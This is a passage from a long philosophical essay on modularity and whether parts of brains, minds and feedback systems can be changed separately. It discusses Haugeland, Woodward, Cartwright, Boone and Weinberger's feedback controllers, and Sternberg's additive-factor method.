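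If Pessoa is right, silencing a brain area will often impair several functions, and which ones may depend on what the brain is doing. That is a good reason to doubt that interventions on single areas have selective effects, but changing an area's own rule may still be possible. In Kolchinsky and colleagues' ring of equally linked variables, modules formed as the system ran, while the rule for every variable stayed the same.

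Bammel concludes that the dispute over modules was never purely empirical, because the two sides have different standards for a good explanation. This is plausible for the dispute over whether the brain is best explained as a whole. Someone who thinks an explanation must identify what each part does will not be satisfied by a description of shifting networks, however accurate its predictions are. Whether parts can be changed separately is a much more empirical question, because once both sides agree on the parts and the timescale, they can change one part and see what happens to the others.

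### Haugeland on narrow interfaces

The philosopher John Haugeland made a more radical argument in *Mind embodied and embedded*, an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998). He claimed that mind, body and world mingle so thoroughly that the mingling undermines the distinction between them. He called this "intimacy", a stronger relation than interdependence, since interdependent things can still be distinct.

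The argument starts from a definition of a component quoted in *Haugeland on Systems*, a post on the Brains blog. A component is a relatively independent and self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple, as between an electric plug and its socket. If two things interact intensely across a wide area of contact, they have no interface between them, so by this definition they are not two components.

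Simon used an ant on a beach to argue that a simple creature can trace a complicated path, because the complications come from the beach. Haugeland used the same example to argue that if the ant constantly responds to details of the surface, and those responses determine its path, then we should treat ant and beach as a single unit to understand the path. He extended the idea to a driver who gets from Berkeley to San Jose by choosing the right road and staying on it to the end. Because the driver relies on the road for much of the navigation, Haugeland counted the road as part of the system that finds the way.

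He then applied the definition to the nerves between brain and hand. If the mind were a separate component that gave the body orders, the nerves would have to be a narrow interface carrying simple, well-defined instructions. Haugeland thought they carry high-bandwidth signals that don't divide into such instructions. When someone presses a piano key, for example, the signals the muscles need depend on where the finger already is and what the rest of the hand is doing, so there may be no single pattern that means "press". In *Having Thought* he concludes that the mind and the fingers form one closely knit unit.

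Haugeland did not extend this conclusion to the liver or the intestines, and he allowed that Simon might be right about the glands. He also held that which close interactions matter depends on what we are trying to understand.

The mechanists' best reply draws on the second of these limits. The ant and the beach jointly determine the path, but each can be changed alone. Someone could rake the beach flat without altering the ant, or put the same ant on a kitchen floor, where it would respond to the surface by the same rule and trace a different path. This is compatible with treating the ant and the beach as one unit for the purpose of explaining the path, which may well be right.

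The many nerves connecting a brain to its hands make the parts hard to swap, because a brain that has learned to control one pair of hands couldn't simply be connected to another. But the parts can still be altered separately. A surgeon can shorten a tendon in the hand without touching the brain, though the patient may then have to relearn some movements.

According to *Haugeland on Systems*, Haugeland's definition of a component may suit some electronic systems but suits some biological ones much less well. If so, two brain areas with thousands of connections between them could fail to meet his definition and still be components in Bechtel's looser sense.

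### When each part's contribution depends on the others

The philosopher Andy Clark named the dynamicists' central idea "continuous reciprocal causation". In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), he explained that it occurs when one system continuously affects another and is simultaneously affected by it. One of his examples is a small jazz group improvising, where each musician responds to the others while changing what they play.

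The Watt governor also meets that definition, although its parts are easy to tell apart. Michael Wheeler's argument in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) therefore needed a stronger condition: each component's contribution depends on those of many others and may change radically over time. Explaining a system by its homunculi requires us to say what each part contributes, so the more continuous reciprocal causation a system contains, the less of it we can explain this way. Wheeler regarded the amount in real brains as an open empirical question. Clark was more conciliatory and expected cognitive science to need both component-based and dynamical explanations.

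Zednik (2011) accepts that when brain and body are in constant feedback, it may be difficult or impossible to assign an operation to one part. He argues that mechanistic explanation is still possible without this strict localization, because some dynamical models still describe identifiable parts and what they do together.

A further reply is that a part's contribution is different from the rule it follows. A rectangle 3 cm wide and 4 cm long has an area of 12 cm². It makes no sense to ask how much of that area comes from the width, but anyone can change the width without changing the length. Similarly, a drummer's contribution to improvised jazz may depend entirely on what the others are playing, but the group can still replace the drummer. Clark and Wheeler's argument therefore gives strong support to explaining some systems as wholes, but much less to the claim that their parts can't be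 changed separately.

One of Wheeler's examples, the GasNet, comes closer to supporting that second claim. GasNets are artificial neural networks in which some units release a simulated gas that spreads to nearby units and changes how they respond to their inputs. In an ordinary network, a unit can change only the inputs that other units receive. If we treat the way a unit responds to its inputs as its rule, then a change to one part of a GasNet does alter the rules of other parts.

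We can avoid that conclusion by redescribing the network. If we treat the gas concentration as another variable, each unit has a fixed rule for responding to its inputs and the gas, and a programmer can edit one unit's rule without changing the others. The programmer of a simulated network already has these rules in code, but researchers studying a brain would have to discover them. Until they did, they might not know how to alter one area's responses without altering another's.

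### Explaining a whole without its parts

Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero challenged the mechanists in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2013). They argued that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both. Mechanists would then have to stretch the meaning of "mechanistic" or accept exceptions. Silberstein and Chemero drew on research that explains the brain's behaviour by the overall pattern of connections in its network. One such pattern, which no single area has by itself, is the "small world", in which most connections are local but a few long ones make it possible to get from any area to any other in a few steps.

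A simpler explanation of the same type concerns wagging both index fingers. At low speeds people can comfortably wag them in phase, so that they mirror each other, or in antiphase, so that they alternate. As the speed increases, antiphase becomes unstable and people slip into phase. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this with a single variable, φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

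φ' = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The in-phase pattern is φ = 0 and antiphase is φ = 180°. When a and b are positive, in-phase is always stable, but antiphase is stable only while b/a is more than a quarter. In the model, faster wagging lowers b/a, and once it falls below a quarter, antiphase is no longer an attractor and the fingers move into phase. The equation contains no term for the left finger, the right finger or any area of the brain.

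The mechanists David Kaplan and Carl Craver replied to dynamicists in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables and their relations correspond to parts of a mechanism and what those parts do. By that standard, the finger equation describes the switch from antiphase very well but doesn't yet explain it. Silberstein and Chemero would say it does. Bammel seems right, at least here, that the two sides disagree about standards rather than facts.

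Whichever standard we adopt, the equation's success doesn't show that the fingers are inseparable, because we can change one finger and still model the pair with one variable. For example, taping a small weight to one finger makes it naturally wag more slowly than the other. Modellers represent this difference by adding a constant to the right-hand side of the equation. If a and b are both 1 and the constant is 0.5, the in-phase pattern shifts so that one finger stays about 6° ahead of the other.

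A small-world network model of the brain lists areas and the connections between them, and a researcher can delete an area from the model and recalculate the rest. The small-world pattern is a property of the whole network, but the model treats every area and connection as something that could have been different.

### Rules that change with use

Some features of brains do support the claim that their parts can't be changed separately. A single physical feature may appear in the rules for two parts, as the shared wall did for the two rooms. Brains also learn, so the strengths of their connections change. Bammel distinguishes the forming and dissolving of networks of areas, which takes milliseconds to minutes, from the strengthening and weakening of connections, which takes minutes to years.

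Over a few seconds, most connection strengths in a brain are effectively constant and form part of each area's rule. Over several months, they change depending on activity in other areas. Surgery on one area may therefore change only that area's rule on the day of the operation, but the rules of connected areas can change in the following weeks as those areas adapt to different input.

A mechanist could answer by treating the connection strengths as part of the brain's state and using "rule" only for whatever governs how they change. One area's rule would then no longer alter another's. But a surgeon who cut or strengthened a connection would have changed only the brain's state, and later learning might undo the change.

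## Does feedback make separate interventions impossible?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can intervene on one part at a time in a system with a lot of feedback.

In 1999 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended a condition, causal modularity, that makes the issue more precise. They took each equation in a causal model to stand for a separate mechanism, and called the model modular if any one mechanism could be disrupted while the others kept working. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* quotes a fuller definition that Woodward published in 2008. Each equation must continue to hold when someone changes its right-hand variables, at least within some range. It must also be possible to intervene on its left-hand variable in a way that disrupts only that equation.

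Boone's example is a mousetrap. One equation gives the hammer's starting position based on the catch and the holding bar. Another gives the force of the blow based on the hammer's starting position and the strength of the spring. If someone pulls the hammer back by hand, the catch and the holding bar no longer determine where it starts, but the equation for the force still holds. We could combine the two into one equation that gives the force based on the catch, the bar and the spring. It would fit an undisturbed trap equally well, but we couldn't use it to predict what happens when someone moves the hammer by hand.

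A system is causally modular if someone could change each of its equations separately. Boone points out that this is a weaker requirement than modularity in biology, where modules are distinct subsystems such as limbs. A system may meet it without dividing neatly into subsystems.

### What counts as a mechanism

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, defines a mechanism partly by whether its components can be changed separately. On this definition, a model describes a mechanism only if it divides the mechanism into components and we could, in principle, change the rule for each one without changing the rules for the others. The model must also let us work out how the whole would behave after such a change.

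His simplest example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block down, and friction resists with a force equal to a coefficient times the force pressing the block against the surface. On a 30° slope with a coefficient of 0.2, the block accelerates at 3.2 m/s². Greasing the slope might halve the coefficient, which would raise the acceleration to 4.1 m/s² without affecting the rule for gravity. Moving the slope to the Moon would weaken gravity and so reduce the force pressing the block against the surface, but friction would still be 0.2 times that force. Here, too, the choice of variables matters. If we wrote friction directly in terms of the block's mass and the angle of the slope, moving to the Moon would seem to change both rules.

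Woodward's biological example contains feedback, though he doesn't discuss it. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes that break down lactose, but only when lactose is present. Otherwise, a repressor protein blocks the genes for the enzymes. Lactose produces a substance that disables the repressor, and the enzymes then use up the lactose that triggered their production. Bacteria with a faulty repressor gene make the enzymes all the time, but the enzyme genes work as before. If one of the enzyme genes is faulty too, the bacteria can't make that enzyme. Given working copies of both genes, they make it for a while, then stop once they have built up enough repressor to block its gene.

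Woodward thinks mechanisms in mechanics and molecular biology often pass this test, but he is more doubtful about psychology. Psychologists often draw the mind as boxes joined by arrows, but in his view they rarely give convincing evidence that anyone could change the boxes separately.

### Cartwright's toaster

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many ordinary causal systems are not modular. She means that some of their effects have no cause that can move them through their whole range without affecting anything else. In a toaster, for example, moving a lever pushes out the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it, so nothing can move the rack alone as long as the toaster works as designed.

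Hausman's reply to cases like this is that the causes people usually mention are only part of the complete cause, which also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances. Two effects of the same lever are unlikely to share all of these. For example, the rack depends on the bolts, but the circuit doesn't. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes it a toaster of that design, and so part of why its causal laws are what they are, rather than a cause at work inside it.

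That answer helps the case for causal modularity as Woodward defines it, because removing the bolts changes the rule that links the rack to the lever and leaves the rule for the circuit as it was. Cartwright is aware of this kind of modularity, in which one law changes and the rest stay the same, but she sets it aside, saying only that she sees no reason to assume the right alternative arrangement must always be possible. The toaster therefore shows that a part may have no cause of its own while the machine runs normally, but not that the part's rule can't be changed separately.

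Her second example is a bomb that nobody can defuse. Its mechanism works only in a vacuum, and the builder has sealed it so well that nobody can reach one step without affecting all of them. If causation required that each step could be changed separately, either nobody could build such a bomb or its steps would not cause one another, and neither seems plausible.

Woodward would answer that an intervention only has to be possible in principle. This preserves the claim that the steps are causes, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to defuse the bomb. So we need to distinguish a mechanism in which one rule could differ while the others stayed the same from one in which someone has the means to make that change.

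Cartwright also shows that an intervention can be useful without being clean. If it affects the outcome by several routes, we can still learn the effect of one of them, provided we know the total effect of the others. For example, giving patients a drug in a trial also gives them attention and hope, which may help them recover. Experimenters usually give the control group a similar-looking treatment and compare the two groups, rather than look for a way to give the drug without the attention and hope.

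Cartwright continued the dispute in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002), a comment on Hausman and Woodward's paper. Hausman and Woodward had argued for the causal Markov condition, which states that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from any other variables except its effects. In their reply, *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in this argument. They reconstructed it, but said that some of her other criticisms had not persuaded them.

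### Equations that share variables

Vervoort (2011), in *The Manipulability Account of Causation applied to Physical Systems*, argues that the equations of physics are almost never modular because they are coupled, meaning that each equation shares at least one variable with another. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism are coupled, and so are the equations for a circuit in which one source drives current through three resistors in parallel. In Vervoort's view, an intervention sets the value of a variable while the constants and the form of every equation stay fixed, so a change to one variable spreads to all those linked to it.

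Suppose the source in his circuit supplies 12 volts and the resistors are 2, 3 and 6 ohms. Each current is the voltage divided by the resistance, so the three currents are 6, 4 and 2 amps, for a total of 12 amps. If someone sets the 6-amp current to 3 amps and every equation still holds, the voltage must drop to 6 volts, and the other two currents must also halve.

Vervoort saw no way to change one current alone in this circuit, but he quotes the passage from Woodward's 2003 book that contains the answer. Woodward's interventions replace an equation. Opening a switch next to the 2-ohm resistor replaces the equation for its current with "current = 0". The source still supplies 12 volts, the other resistors still carry 4 and 2 amps, and the total current drops to 6 amps. Halving all the currents requires someone to turn down the source, which is a different action. We can't tell from the algebra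 alone which of these someone has done, because we can solve the same equation for the current or for the voltage.

The circuit is still modular even if its parts affect one another. Suppose the source is a 24-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm. With all three resistors connected, it still delivers 12 volts to them. When someone opens the switch, the battery supplies less current and loses less voltage internally, so the remaining resistors get 16 volts. Their currents rise from 4 and 2 amps to about 5.3 and 2.7, but each current still equals the voltage divided by the same resistance.

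Maxwell's equations are a harder case, because nobody can stop one of them from holding. Woodward treats them as prime examples of laws, unlike the rules for springs, gears and sliding blocks, which hold only while those things stay intact. Vervoort himself mentions that solving Maxwell's equations for a particular device requires further equations that describe its materials, and an engineer can change those further equations by using a different material. Causal modularity is therefore more plausible as a claim about things made of parts than about every equation in physics.

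### Organisms that compensate for a missing part

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell bases her objection on biology, especially on experiments in which researchers disable ("knock out") a gene in mice. These knockouts often have little or no visible effect. Mitchell says this happens in up to 30% of cases, though other estimates are between 10% and 15%.

One possible explanation is redundancy, in which a spare copy of the gene takes over (language models can also contain backup components). Mitchell thinks that in other cases removing a gene causes the whole network to reorganise, which changes how the remaining genes interact. She concludes that such networks are not modular, and expects the same of any physical system with complex feedback.

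Boone first questions the evidence, arguing that a mouse may look normal because nobody has run the right test. In its first few years, the German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown abnormalities in 95% of them. One knockout strain seemed healthy in test after test until researchers made the mice swim for three minutes in a stress study. The mice stayed wet longer than normal mice because their coats held nearly twice as much water. This led the researchers to a gland defect that also left the mice unable to control their temperature properly.

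Boone accepts that some organisms compensate for missing parts, but thinks they often do so through feedback. Spiders can shed two or three legs and still walk and detect prey. Just after losing a leg, however, a spider walks badly because it still moves the remaining legs as if it had all eight. It later adjusts its movements in response to feedback. The delay gives researchers time to find out what the missing leg did before the rest of the body adapts.

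His most detailed case is a 2005 study by Swensen and Bean of Purkinje cells, large neurons that fire in bursts and help to control movement. A flow of sodium into the cell drives the bursts. The cells kept firing in bursts even when Swensen and Bean used a drug to reduce this flow by up to about 50%. The drug also changed the shape of each electrical spike, which roughly halved the flow of potassium out of the cell. Because less sodium flowed in and less potassium flowed out, the net current hardly changed. The drug had therefore reduced the potassium flow without changing the rule for how that flow affects the net current.

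Swensen and Bean also studied cells from mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel. These cells fired in bursts too, but for a different reason. More calcium flowed into them, and that calcium triggered less outflow of potassium than it would in a normal cell.

Boone argues that both cases are compatible with modularity because the changes are effects of the intervention. The argument works for the drug but is less convincing for the missing gene, where the link between calcium and potassium itself had changed, so one of the other rules did not stay the same. Counting that case as modular because the missing gene caused the change relaxes the definition Boone quoted. He accepts that a system may be modular only on a particular timescale, and that it will appear non-modular if feedback acts faster than researchers can measure. Mitchell therefore seems right about some slow changes,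 in which an organism rebuilds its own parts, but wrong to expect modularity to fail wherever there is complex feedback.

### A regulator with two equations

Feedback can compensate for a disturbance without changing any rules. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, and let u be the heat supplied by a controller, with negative values meaning cooling. Let d be heat from another source, such as sunlight through a window. The rules are:

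x' = −x + u + d

u' = −kx

The term −x is the heat lost to the outside, assuming the outdoor air is at the target temperature. While the room is too warm, the controller keeps reducing u at a rate set by the positive number k.

Suppose x and u are both 0 when the sun comes out and d becomes 2. If k is 0.25, x climbs to about 1.5 after 2 units of time, then falls to about 0.13 by t = 10 and continues towards 0. By then u is close to −2, which cancels the heat from the sun. The table shows what happens under various interventions while d remains 2:

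| Intervention | Rule for x afterwards | Rule for u afterwards | x settles at | u settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x' = −x + u + 2 | u' = −kx | 0 | −2 |
| Hold u at 0 | unchanged | u = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clamp x at 1 | x = 1 | unchanged | 1 | never: falls without limit |
| Halve the heat loss | x' = −0.5x + u + 2 | unchanged | 0 | −2 |
| Raise the target by 1 | unchanged | u' = −k(x − 1) | 1 | −1 |

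Feedback doesn't make separate interventions impossible, because each intervention replaces one rule and leaves the other unchanged. But the effects aren't confined to the part whose rule has changed. Holding u at 0 moves x, and clamping x makes u drift without limit. Halving the heat loss changes the room's rule but has no lasting effect on either variable. If someone adds a heater of strength 3 to the room, the temperature returns to its target, and the only lasting effect is that the controller's u goes from −2 to −5.

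We also can't work out these effects by watching the system when nothing disturbs it. While d is 0, x and u both stay at 0, so anyone who switched off the controller would see no change and conclude that it did nothing. The knockout mice similarly seemed healthy until they had to swim.

Watching the system while d changes can also mislead. If d changes slowly, u follows it closely in the opposite direction and x barely moves. The sunlight will then correlate strongly with the controller and very little with the room's temperature, even though it affects the controller only by warming the room.

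Many statistical methods for finding causes assume that a cause and its effect will be correlated, an assumption known as causal faithfulness. Boone (2019) argues in *Functional Robustness* that systems that compensate for disturbances tend to violate it. The usual counterexamples involve two effects that cancel out, such as exercise that burns calories but also makes someone eat more. Defenders of the assumption reply that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that this reply doesn't apply to feedback. In the regulator, x returns to 0 for every positive k and every constant d, so no coincidence is needed.

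Weinberger also thinks that such feedback helps to explain why we can find separate causes in complex systems. The room's temperature depends in the short run on the sunlight, the heat loss and the controller, but once the system has settled, the temperature depends only on the target. This answers the worry that nothing in a highly connected system can have causes of its own, but only for systems that settle.

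### What the Watt governor controls

The Watt governor, whose spinning arms adjust an engine's steam valve, is also a feedback controller, but it doesn't return the engine to a fixed speed. Weinberger bases his causal model of it on an equation for the engine:

Iω' = P₁ − P

Here ω' is the rate at which the engine's speed changes, and I is its rotational inertia. P₁ is the turning force from the steam and P is the opposing force from the load, such as a row of looms. The speed is steady only when P₁ equals P.

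While the speed is changing, it determines the angle of the arms, and the angle determines the supply of steam. The steam and the load together determine how the speed changes next. In Weinberger's model, the causal order is different once the engine has settled. The load determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam determines the angle at which the arms must rest, and the angle determines the speed.

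A heavier load therefore leaves the engine running more slowly. If the load requires 30 cm arms to rest at 34° instead of 53°, the spindle turns about 60 times a minute instead of 70. The load normally has a fairly weak effect on speed, and most descriptions, including Weinberger's own in 2023, present the governor as keeping speed constant or nearly so. He now thinks this hides how it works. If the speed never changed, the arms would never move and the steam supply could not adjust. The governor reliably matches the steam to the load.

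Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error. If the room's controller used it, with u = −kx, the temperature would settle d/(1 + k) degrees above the target. With d = 2 and k = 4, the room would stay 0.4 degrees too warm. A larger k would make the error smaller but never remove it, because the controller makes no correction when the error is zero.

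The regulator in the table uses integral control, in which the correction builds up for as long as the error lasts. A car's cruise control also works this way, though engineers didn't achieve it until the 1920s. An integral controller needs some way to keep track of its target. In the regulator, the target is part of the rule for u, and changing that rule moves the room to a new temperature. The Watt governor contains nothing that corresponds to a desired speed, so getting a different speed requires changing something else, such as the length of the arms.

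### Fixing a variable or letting it go

The table shows two ways to keep the room one degree warmer. Raising the target lets x move, and the controller settles at −1. Clamping x at 1 requires an outside device, which the controller works against.

With k = 0.25, the controller's output falls from −2 to −12 over 40 units of time. By then, the device must supply 11 units of heat to keep the room from cooling. If someone removes the device, the temperature drops to about 7 degrees below the target before it recovers, assuming the cooler is powerful enough. Removing a clamp can disturb the temperature even if the clamp held it exactly at the target. If someone clamps x at 0 before the sun comes out, u never adjusts to the sunlight, and the room overheats when the clamp is removed.

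Weinberger argues that controlling a system is different from holding its variables fixed. A steam engine's governor can match the steam supply to the load only if the engine's speed is free to change, so fixing the speed would break the feedback loop. Someone can instead control the steam supply by changing the load and letting the speed vary.

His everyday example is a congested highway. Adding a lane often fails to reduce congestion for long, because quicker journeys attract more drivers until the road is full again. Planners who understand this loop tend to prefer measures that reduce demand, such as charging people to drive at busy times.

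Which causal model we should use also depends on whether we clamp a variable or let it go. Setting both rates in the regulator to zero gives its equilibrium equations. The controller's rule for u becomes −kx = 0, which fixes the temperature at x = 0. The room's rule for x becomes −x + u + 2 = 0, which fixes the controller's output at u = x − 2.

If we treat these as ordinary causal equations, some of our predictions will be wrong. Replacing x = 0 with x = 1 gives u = −1, which is correct if someone raises the target but wrong if they clamp the temperature. Replacing the equation for u with u = 0 gives x = 0, but switching off the controller actually raises x to 2.

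Denver Dash and Marek Druzdzel argue that we should reject any causal model that makes false predictions about interventions on its own variables. In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger replies that this requirement is arbitrary. An equilibrium model describes a system whose variables are free to settle, and holding one of them fixed creates a different system. The model can still correctly predict the effects of changing the sunlight or the target.

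Weinberger's defence works for someone who also knows the dynamic equations, because these show which variables must stay free. Dash was concerned about people who have only measurements of a system at rest. They may infer the equilibrium model without realising that it fails for some interventions, and Weinberger concedes that they couldn't discover this from the model itself. To find out, they would have to disturb the system and observe it until it settles or it becomes clear that it won't.

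## How do psychologists test whether two processes are separate?

Psychologists have to infer from behaviour whether two processes are separate, because they can't look up the rule for a mental process as a programmer can. They also disagree about what "separate" means. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor listed nine marks of a module, including speed and automatic operation. The central one is informational encapsulation, which means that the process can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception contains modules like this but reasoning does not.

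A process is encapsulated if a person's beliefs don't affect how it runs, so encapsulation is a claim about coupling. A process that constantly used a person's beliefs would not be encapsulated, but practice or a drug might still change its rule without changing any other process's rule.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines two processes as modules if each can be changed without changing the other, a broader definition than Fodor's. Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage and look for double dissociations, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs function A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A.

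### One factor for each process

Sternberg's test requires two factors that an experimenter can vary: one that changes process A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. Experimenters can't observe mental processes directly, so they look for this pattern in measurements. A pure measure reflects only one process, while a composite measure reflects several.

One of Sternberg's examples of pure measures comes from an experiment that Seth Roberts published in 1981. Ten rats had learned to press a lever for food, which became available a fixed time after a light or sound came on. On trials without food, they pressed faster and faster until about when food was due, then slowed down. Roberts measured when the rats pressed fastest (peak time) and how fast they pressed then (peak rate).

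| Change | Effect on peak time | Effect on peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Food due after 40 seconds instead of 20 | +20 ± 1 seconds | −1.3 ± 2.5 presses a minute |
| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | +1.1 ± 1.0 seconds | +42 ± 5 presses a minute |

The ± figures show the uncertainty, estimated from differences among the rats. Delaying the food changed when the rats pressed fastest (the peak time) but had no clear effect on how fast they pressed then (the peak rate). Making food more frequent changed the peak rate but had no clear effect on the peak time. Sternberg concludes that the rats have a clock and a separate process that controls the rate of pressing. Later results fit this division. Interrupting the signal early in a trial changed only the peak time, and feeding experienced rats before the session changed only the peak rate.

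All four results in the table matter. If Roberts had only delayed the food, peak rate might have stayed the same because nothing could change it. The bottom row shows a factor that does change peak rate but has little or no effect on the clock.

The two results near zero need the most care, because an imprecise experiment would also fail to find an effect. Both are fairly convincing because they are tiny compared with the effects of 20 seconds and 42 presses a minute. But Roberts didn't test late food combined with infrequent food, so we don't know whether the pattern would hold for that combination.

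### Adding up reaction times

Reaction time is a composite measure, because everything that happens between seeing a stimulus and responding contributes to it. To use it, Sternberg needs a combination rule for how the processes contribute. If the processes are stages that each start when the previous one ends, the reaction time is the sum of their durations.

Suppose that blurring the stimulus in some task slows people's responses by 50 ms, and that an awkward response rule slows them by 80 ms. If the blur slows only an early stage that identifies the stimulus, and the awkward rule slows only a later stage that selects the response, then the two together should add 130 ms. If they add 170 ms instead, the blur adds 50 ms with the normal rule but 90 ms with the awkward one, which counts against the hypothesis that the two factors act on separate, successive stages.

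Sternberg introduced this test, the additive-factor method, in 1969. Sanders, in *Reaction processes*, contrasts it with the nineteenth-century method of Franciscus Donders, which added a stage to a task. Sternberg's method keeps the same stages but makes some of them harder, so researchers don't have to assume that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged.

In 1982, Sanders and two colleagues used the method to study sleep deprivation. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots and responded aloud. Sometimes extra dots degraded the patterns. In some sessions people named the digit, and in others they followed an unfamiliar rule, such as saying "three" when they saw a 2. They did the task after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory.

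Losing a night's sleep added 17 ms to people's response times when the digits were intact and 98 ms when they were degraded. But the unfamiliar rule added about the same amount of time whether or not people had slept, and whether or not the digits were degraded. Sternberg infers that sleep loss slows stimulus identification but does not affect response selection. This is surprising, because we might expect a tired person to be slower at everything.

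The evidence for the additive effects is less secure than it looks. An additive model fitted the average times to within about 1 ms for sleep and the response rule, and about 3 ms for degradation and the response rule. But the original data no longer exist, so Sternberg read the averages off a published graph and couldn't calculate how much the effects varied from person to person.

Additive effects don't prove that processes occur in successive stages, either. Roberts and Sternberg examined two other models that predict additive effects on average reaction time: a cascade, in which later processes start before earlier ones have finished, and a model in which responses can take alternate pathways. These models can predict different distributions of reaction times. Sternberg reports that analysing the distributions from an experiment similar to the sleep study strengthened the case for stages.

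### Why failure is less informative than success

Each of these tests evaluates a joint hypothesis. Roberts's experiment tested both whether the clock and the control of pressing were separate and whether peak time and peak rate were pure measures of them. A successful prediction supports both parts of the hypothesis, but a failed one may mean that only one part is wrong.

A test that uses a composite measure can fail because the assumed combination rule is wrong, even if the processes are separate. Suppose the awkward response rule makes people repeat the whole process after one run in six, instead of slowing a stage. The average time then rises by a fifth, from 400 to 480 ms, so the response rule still adds 80 ms. With a blurred stimulus, each run takes 450 ms and the average becomes 540 ms. The two factors together add 140 ms instead of the 130 ms expected under an additive rule, although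 one affects only the duration of a run and the other only the chance of repeating it. Their effects multiply, and Sternberg's method allows for a multiplicative rule. An experimenter who assumed addition would wrongly count the result as evidence against separate modules.

The freedom to choose a rule also makes it easier to find modules that aren't there. Taking logarithms turns multiplicative effects into additive ones, so someone who tried enough transformations might find one that made the data look modular. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, discusses this problem of nonlinearity. It points out that experimenters usually want to infer the number of modules from the data, whereas Sternberg's formal analysis starts with the modules and derives what the data should look like. Two factors could have additive effects on a single process,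 for instance if each added a fixed amount of work.

Sternberg claims that experimenters can demonstrate modularity, given precise enough data, but can't demonstrate its absence, because they may not have tried the right factor. His example is signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two stimuli apart from how willing they are to give a particular answer. For years, the supposed measure of willingness also changed when researchers changed the stimuli, which suggested that the two processes were not separate. Later experiments with pigeons indicated that the measure was sound and that researchers had been using the wrong factor to control willingness. With a different factor, the two processes were approximately modular.

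This asymmetry makes it hard to refute a claim of modularity. Sternberg argues that if we fail repeatedly, we should gradually conclude that we have divided the process in the wrong place or that it is too integrated to divide. He also regards any single success as tentative, so one experiment may not be enough to demonstrate modularity.

### Dissociations after brain damage

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair people's ability to tell things apart by sight. If they can still do so normally by touch, sight may depend on a separate area, or it may be more vulnerable to damage. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had impaired touch but normal sight.

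Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes two famous patients, HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of HM's temporal lobes, he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet his ability to learn new material was normal. The dominant theory of the time held that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM's case was consistent with that theory, but KF's conflicted with it and made psychologists look for another route. KF's case fits the view of the cognitive scientist Chater, who rejects double dissociation as a general test for modules but thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

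Inferences like these depend on what neuropsychologists call the subtractivity assumption, which is that brain damage may remove or impair components of the mind but can't add new ones. Patients may still find new uses for their remaining components.

Even when that assumption holds, different degrees of damage to a single system can look like a double dissociation. Suppose that performance on task I holds up well until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily:

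| Patient | Score on task I | Score on task II |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| B, severe damage | 10% | 30% |

Suppose patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does better on task II than on task I, but both tasks use the same system. To avoid wrongly inferring separate systems, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed comparing the patients with each other on each task. A should do better than B on task I, and B should do better than A on task II. Here A does better than B on both tasks, so these scores fail the test.

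Shallice also gives an example where no such comparison solves the problem. Two people may be blind in different parts of the visual field, so each can see where the other can't. The brain cells for the two parts are in different places, so an injury could damage either set alone. But it would be odd to call the two sets separate modules, because they do the same job at neighbouring points of one continuous map.

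Another reservation, from Sternberg, is that double dissociations usually compare two tasks, each of which may involve many processes. Finding that damage can affect one task without the other doesn't tell us how to divide either task into parts, unless we already have a theory of how people perform that task.

### Dissociations in damaged networks

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argues against what she calls the locality assumption, that undamaged components work as they did before the damage. She links this assumption to encapsulation, since a component that doesn't draw on the others should not change when they are damaged. If components interact constantly, damage to one may change what the others do.

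One of Farah's examples is patients who have lost much of their knowledge of living things but know far more about objects such as tools. In 1991, she and James McClelland had proposed a network that could reproduce this pattern without the obvious explanation, a separate store for living things. Some of its units represented what things look like and others what they are for. Knowledge of living things relied mostly on appearance, so damage to the visual units impaired it most. The damage also impaired the network's knowledge of non-visual facts about living things, because the units for those facts, though intact, had depended on support from the visual units.

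Farah's argument is strong against the claim that undamaged parts *behave* as before, but weaker against the claim that their rules stay the same. For example, deleting the link into room A of the two-room house cooled room B without changing B's rule. Davies's version of the assumption allows for this, because it holds that undamaged components operate as before only as far as the damage elsewhere permits.

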